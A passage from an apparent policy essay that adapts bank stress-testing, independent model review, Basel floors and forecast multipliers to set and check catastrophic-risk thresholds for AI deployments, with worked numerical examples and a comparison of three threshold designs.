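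Such scenarios cover only what their writers imagine, and Carpenter and colleagues accept that an AI catastrophe could be global and set off further disasters. Publishing them in advance creates another problem. In September, the Federal Reserve voted 6–1 to invite comments on its scenarios and models every year and to average results over two years (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* (鲍), a Chinese news report, says the dissenting governor, Michael Barr, warned that the changes would significantly weaken the test. Banks gain steadier requirements and a chance to find errors in the Fed's models, but an AI developer could train its model to handle a published scenario without making it safer in others. Averaging would also suit AI badly, because if a new model raised a developer's projected deaths from 1,000 to 2,000, the two-year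 average would be only 1,500.

A supervisor also needs to be able to act on a bad result. Judge, in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, attributes much of the credibility of the first US bank stress tests, in 2009, to the $700 billion that Congress had already provided. The Treasury could use this money to rescue any bank that failed the test and couldn't raise enough privately, so supervisors were free to be strict. An AI supervisor who found a dangerous flaw in a widely used model would also find it hard to act if hospitals or payment systems depended on the model. Mehta would require shutdown plans, modelled on the "living wills" in which large banks explain how to wind themselves up safely.

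The scenarios can be ranked without exact probabilities. In one class of risk measures that Nagaraj and Lee use, the measured risk is the highest value of

expected harm − penalty

across all the scenarios considered. Bank supervisors would give implausible scenarios a larger penalty. For AI agents, Nagaraj and Lee base the penalty on what the attack would cost the attacker. Suppose a cheap attack has an expected harm of 40 deaths and a penalty of 5, while an elaborate one has an expected harm of 100 and a penalty of 80. The results are 35 and 20, so the cheap attack sets the measured risk. If AI made the elaborate attack cheaper and its penalty fell to 30, that attack would set the risk instead, at 70. The weakness is that someone has to convert attack costs into deaths, and no record of past attacks can settle the rate.

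A reverse stress test starts from an unacceptable result and works back to what could cause it. In the invented infrastructure example, a 1% safeguard failure rate led to 10 expected deaths a year. The company would reach a limit of 30 if safeguards failed 3% of the time, or if attempts doubled and the failure rate rose to 1.5%. Staff can then look for ways this might happen, such as attackers all switching to the method that works best.

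This is more useful for AI than a more precise estimate, because it directs testers to the assumptions that matter most. But it doesn't measure how likely the breach is, and a company can make itself look robust by starting from a low central estimate. If the company had assumed 200 deaths per success instead of 2,000, safeguards would have to fail 30% of the time before it reached the limit.

### Challenging the risk model

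Banks also ask experts who did not build a model to look for its faults. Three US agencies revised their advice on this practice in April 2026, in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. They say these reviewers need expertise, enough independence to stay objective and enough influence to get changes made. Where a model relies heavily on expert judgement, the agencies recommend assessing that judgement by comparing the model's results with later outcomes. They also want banks to consider all their models together, because one mistaken assumption could affect several of them. An AI developer has the same problem if its cyber and biological risk models both assume that few attackers are skilled.

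The guidance is not binding, although supervisors can still act against unsafe practices. It excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies consider too new and fast-changing to cover. But it defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. A program that simulates attacks to estimate yearly deaths would fit that definition, so the guidance's principles suit a developer's risk estimate better than the AI system itself.

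The AI version is an outside review of the risk estimate. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report came close to this, but Anthropic could have vetoed it, and METR had no power to stop a release. Kelly's *Putting the Genie Back in the Bottle* suggests a non-profit self-regulatory body that would certify AI systems after examining companies' confidential data and algorithms. This would solve the problem of access and save each customer from repeating the tests. But an industry-run body might go easy on its members, so it would need outside funding or public oversight.

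Another weakness is that the US guidance lets a bank use a model before finishing its review if there is an urgent business need, as long as the bank pays more attention to the model's limits and controls. AI developers could easily invoke such an exception, since a rival is nearly always about to release something. A review that ends after the release may come too late to prevent irreversible harm.

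### Floors and multipliers

A floor limits how much a company can gain from a favourable model. Under the latest Basel rules, a bank that uses its own models must count at least 72.5% of the risk-weighted assets it would have under the standard method. Risk-weighted assets are a bank's assets adjusted for their riskiness, and they determine its required capital. If the standard method gives 100 and the bank's model gives 40, the bank must use 72.5. The bank's model can therefore reduce the figure by at most 27.5%, whether the bank designed it to measure risk more accurately or to understate it.

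An AI regulator could publish a table of standard risk estimates based on things it can check, such as a model's tool access, number of users and test results. Mehta proposes standard tables for scoring autonomy and reach, and would have companies disclose both their own score and the standard one so that outsiders could see any large gap. Mehta would also set a minimum reach score for very capable models, because a model in a sealed environment could gain access to other systems later.

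The 72.5% floor used for banks would be too high for AI risk estimates, which often differ by factors of ten. Suppose the table gives a deployment an ES of 1,000 deaths. If a developer's safeguards cut this to 100, it would still have to report 725, so it would have little reason to pay for them. A 10% floor would let it report 100, but would also let a dishonest developer report 100 without having reduced the risk. The table would also need frequent updates, and companies would lobby over its entries.

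Basel penalises poor forecasts by applying multipliers to banks with too many VaR exceptions, and an AI supervisor could do the same for forecasts of precursors to catastrophe, such as safeguard failures. For example, if a developer predicted 20 safeguard failures in 10,000 trials and 60 occurred, the supervisor could triple the developer's ES estimate from 500 deaths to 1,500. The multiplier gives the developer a reason to forecast honestly, and the supervisor can apply it long before a catastrophe.

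Basel's multiplier rises by at most a third, so if a developer understated its ES tenfold, the adjusted figure would still be only about 13% of the true one. Using the multiplier also assumes that errors about common events carry over to rare ones. A developer could forecast safeguard failures perfectly and still badly underestimate the deaths from a successful attack. It could also overstate the failure rate to avoid the multiplier, then offset this by lowering its estimate of deaths, which nobody can check. The supervisor should therefore set the inputs that have no data, or take them from an outside panel.

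### Three threshold designs on one deployment

A hypothetical deployment shows how these tools could fit into a threshold. A company wants to offer an AI agent to the public for a year. It estimates that the agent has a 0.5% chance of enabling an attack on hospitals that kills 1,000 people, and a one in 20,000 chance of enabling an engineered pandemic that kills 200,000. The two risks contribute 5 and 10 expected deaths, or 15 in total. Because the chance of either disaster happening is below 1%, the 99% ES is 100 times that total, or 1,500 deaths.

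A regulator might choose one of these rules:

- **ES limit:** the 99% ES must be at most 2,000 deaths.
- **Expected harm with a cap:** expected deaths must be at most 20, and the yearly chance of an irreversible catastrophe, defined here as an event that kills over 100,000 people, must be at most one in 100,000.
- **Capability trigger:** if the model can guide a novice through making a pandemic pathogen, safeguards must fail in at most 0.4% of serious attempts to get that help.

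The deployment meets both the ES limit and the limit on expected deaths, which are the same rule for harms this rare. It fails the cap because a pandemic is five times as likely as the cap allows. If the deployment also has the dangerous capability and its safeguards fail 2% of the time, it fails the third rule too.

The 0.4% comes from a risk model. The company expects one serious attempt every two years, and 0.5% of attackers who get help succeed. The yearly chance of a pandemic is therefore

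0.5 × 0.02 × 0.005 = 0.00005

or one in 20,000. Reducing it to one in 100,000 requires safeguards that fail a fifth as often. With that improvement, expected deaths from a pandemic fall from 10 to 2, and the ES of the whole deployment falls to 700.

| Design | Result | Evidence needed | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ES limit | Pass | The probability and size of every disaster in the tail | Lower the guesses nobody can check, or split the deployment |
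| Expected harm with a cap | Fail | Average harm, plus the chance of crossing the catastrophe line | Lower the guesses, or put the death toll just below the line |
| Capability trigger | Fail | Capability tests, staged attacks and a risk model | Hide the capability, use weak test attackers or bias the risk model |

The ES limit allows the company to offset a higher risk of one disaster with a lower risk of another. If it eliminated the hospital attacks, it could let the chance of a pandemic double to one in 10,000 and still have an ES of exactly 2,000. A regulator who gives pandemics extra weight because of their lasting damage would need either the cap or a definition of loss that includes that damage.

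The cap prevents that trade, but it depends on a death-toll cutoff. If the company revised the pandemic's death toll from 200,000 to 90,000, the event would no longer count as an irreversible catastrophe, and the deployment would pass with 9.5 expected deaths. The cap is also almost impossible to verify directly, because supporting a figure of one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 independent system-years without such a catastrophe. The regulator could use the figure to design safeguards, but should not expect anyone to demonstrate that a system meets it.

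With the capability trigger, testers can measure part of the problem before release. About 750 independent staged attempts without a failure would support a safeguard failure rate of at most 0.4%, with 95% confidence. But a company whose true rate was 0.2% would have at least one failure about 78% of the time, even though its safeguards met the limit. A fairer test would use more attempts and allow a few failures. The regulator should have outsiders design the attacks, because a developer could pass by testing only methods its safeguards already stop.

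The trigger in this example also depends on guesses about how many people will try and how many will succeed. If serious attempts rose from one every two years to five a year, the chance of a pandemic would rise to one in 10,000 even if the company still met the 0.4% standard. The regulator would have to update the risk model and reset the required failure rate as attackers changed.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* found that all five industries it surveyed, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, combine fixed requirements for unacceptable events with estimates of the wider risk. The cap and the trigger could work together in the same way, with the cap as the goal and the trigger as something testers can check. But the paper notes that AI's opacity makes firm guarantees difficult. Engineers can limit a reactor's power with physical parts they understand,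 but nobody can yet inspect a large AI model and confirm that it lacks a dangerous ability. For the worst harms, a regulator could rely more on barriers outside the model, such as separate approval for orders of synthetic DNA, which still work if the developer is wrong about what its model can do.
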